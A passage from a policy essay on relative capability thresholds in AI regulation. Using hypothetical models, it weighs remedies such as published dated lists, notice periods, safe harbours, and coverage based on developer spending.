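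In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue that specific rules give AI developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but can quickly become outdated. Broad principles adapt better when a regulator does not yet know what good practice looks like. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, under close oversight, and making the requirements more specific over time.

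These examples mostly concern how careful a company must be once it knows a law applies. A company unsure whether its security is state of the art can usually improve it a little. But Maple is either covered or not, and a slightly higher score can trigger a whole set of duties. The existing standards therefore support flexible duties better than they support a flexible test for which models are covered.

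Schuett and colleagues also assume that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty, and accept that more specific rules might be preferable if they can't. The assumption is reasonable for leaders such as OpenAI or Google, but they already know that a relative definition covers them. Developers near the line, such as Maple's developer, face most of the uncertainty, and they are likely to have fewer lawyers and less money for precautions they may not need.

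### Publishing the line and giving notice

The simplest fix is for the regulator to publish a dated list every January 1 and July 1, giving the reference model, its score, the line, and the index edition and test settings used. In July, Maple's developer would learn that the line would stay at 146 until January. In August, it could then be sure that a score of 147 would mean duties in October. Releasing or withdrawing Spruce would not affect the line before the next list.

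The drawback is that the line is always somewhat out of date. If the frontier moves 15 points a year, a ten-point margin grows to about 17.5 points after six months. The outdated line is too low, so the law covers some trailing models that the formula would exclude if applied to the current frontier. This is inconvenient for their developers but does little harm to safety. The list also doesn't help a developer planning a model in January predict July's line.

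A law could give developers notice before a new line applies, though only changes that impose new duties need it. A rise in the line frees developers from duties, so it could take effect at once. If the line fell, or a new edition of the index brought in models that were previously not covered, their developers could have six months to prepare. After Spruce's withdrawal in February, for example, Maple would stay unregulated until August. This would delay few automatic updates, because the frontier rarely falls, but it would leave one of the best models on sale without extra duties for half a year. Shorter notice for basic duties, such as reporting serious incidents, would reduce that risk.

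### Fixing a model's status

The regulator could instead settle each model's status permanently on the day of release. Maple would then be covered from October onwards, whatever happened to Spruce. The regulator would still use the frontier to determine the status of every new model, but would not reassess models already on the market.

A model that starts below the line, like the open-weight model Elm, would stay unregulated unless the law also had an absolute floor. Coverage would also depend oddly on release timing. Maple is covered because it came out in October, but an identical model released in December, after Spruce, would never be covered.

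Fixing a model's status at release also comes too late to help with planning. The law could instead use the line in force when the main training run begins. If Maple's run began in March, the line would be 140. Maple's whole forecast range of 141 to 147 lies above that, so its developer would be almost certain of coverage seven months before release. But by October Cedar would lead with 156, putting the line 16 points below the leading model instead of the intended ten. The regulator would also need to define clearly when training begins, especially for a model built from an older one.

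### Protecting honest mistakes

A safe harbour would keep the line where it is but reduce the penalty for misjudging whether a model crosses it. Suppose Maple's developer had run the required tests in August as the published instructions specified, obtained 145, and sent the results to the regulator before release. If the regulator later measured 147 and the line was still at 146, the duties would start after a short compliance period, and the developer would not be fined for the time before they started.

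This protection keeps the automatic updating but weakens enforcement, because a developer could test its model half-heartedly and then claim an honest mistake. The protection should therefore require the developer to keep full records, and should not apply if the developer ignored better evidence, such as higher scores in its own advertising. It should also require the developer to have run the tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a law triggered by dangerous properties would give developers a reason not to investigate them, and protecting developers that skipped the tests would strengthen that reason.

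The regulator could also give binding answers in advance. The American executive order lets developers ask whether a model is covered, but doesn't require an answer by any date or guarantee that the answer will stand. A compulsory law could require a reply within 30 days. If the developer had disclosed its results honestly, the law could also bind the regulator to that reply for a year, even if the threshold moved in the meantime.

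### Covering developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large AI developers as companies, which would avoid most of these problems. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. Maple's developer could tell from its own budget in January whether it was covered, just as an American bank can predict its score using the Federal Reserve's fixed coefficients.

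The law would also no longer need to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust models and combine them with other software, so it is hard to say which changes should require another assessment. A covered company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities in its systems, and also before any decision likely to increase capability greatly. The same approach could cover risks that don't come from any single model, such as poor protection of a valuable training method.

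Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the spending threshold to need fewer updates than a threshold for models, because leading companies change less quickly than their products. Every new model from a covered company would come under the law without an amendment. But because the threshold is fixed at $1 billion, it will cover companies further behind the frontier as AI spending grows. A company that builds the world's best model for $300 million will not be covered.

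They consider two objections. The first is that a company might divide its spending among subsidiaries to keep each one below $1 billion. They answer that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that the few companies at the frontier would find it hard to hide. The second, which they take more seriously, is that dangerous capabilities may spread to many developers behind the frontier. In that case they think rules for the largest companies would still be necessary but might not be adequate, and they admit they have no very good answer for the rest.

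These repairs keep different amounts of automatic updating:

| Repair | What the developer can know | Automatic updating given up |
|---|---|---|
| Dated public list | the line until the next list | changes between lists |
| Notice of new duties | that it will have time to prepare | falls in the line during the notice period |
| Status fixed at release | that later releases will not affect its model | all changes for models already released |
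| Line fixed when training begins | the line that will apply at release | changes during training and afterwards |
| Safe harbour | that an honest mistake will not lead to a fine | none |
| Coverage by spending | its status, from its own budget | the comparison with the frontier |

Ball and Ramakrishnan also mention a combination in which training one sufficiently large model brings the whole company under the law. With a relative trigger, a company could become covered when it releases a model within ten points of the leader, and remain covered until two years after its last such release. Maple's developer would still be unsure about Maple, but it would know before starting work on any model due out in the next two years that the law applied. Only companies approaching the frontier for the first time, or returning after a long absence, would have to guess, and the law could give them a few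 months to comply.
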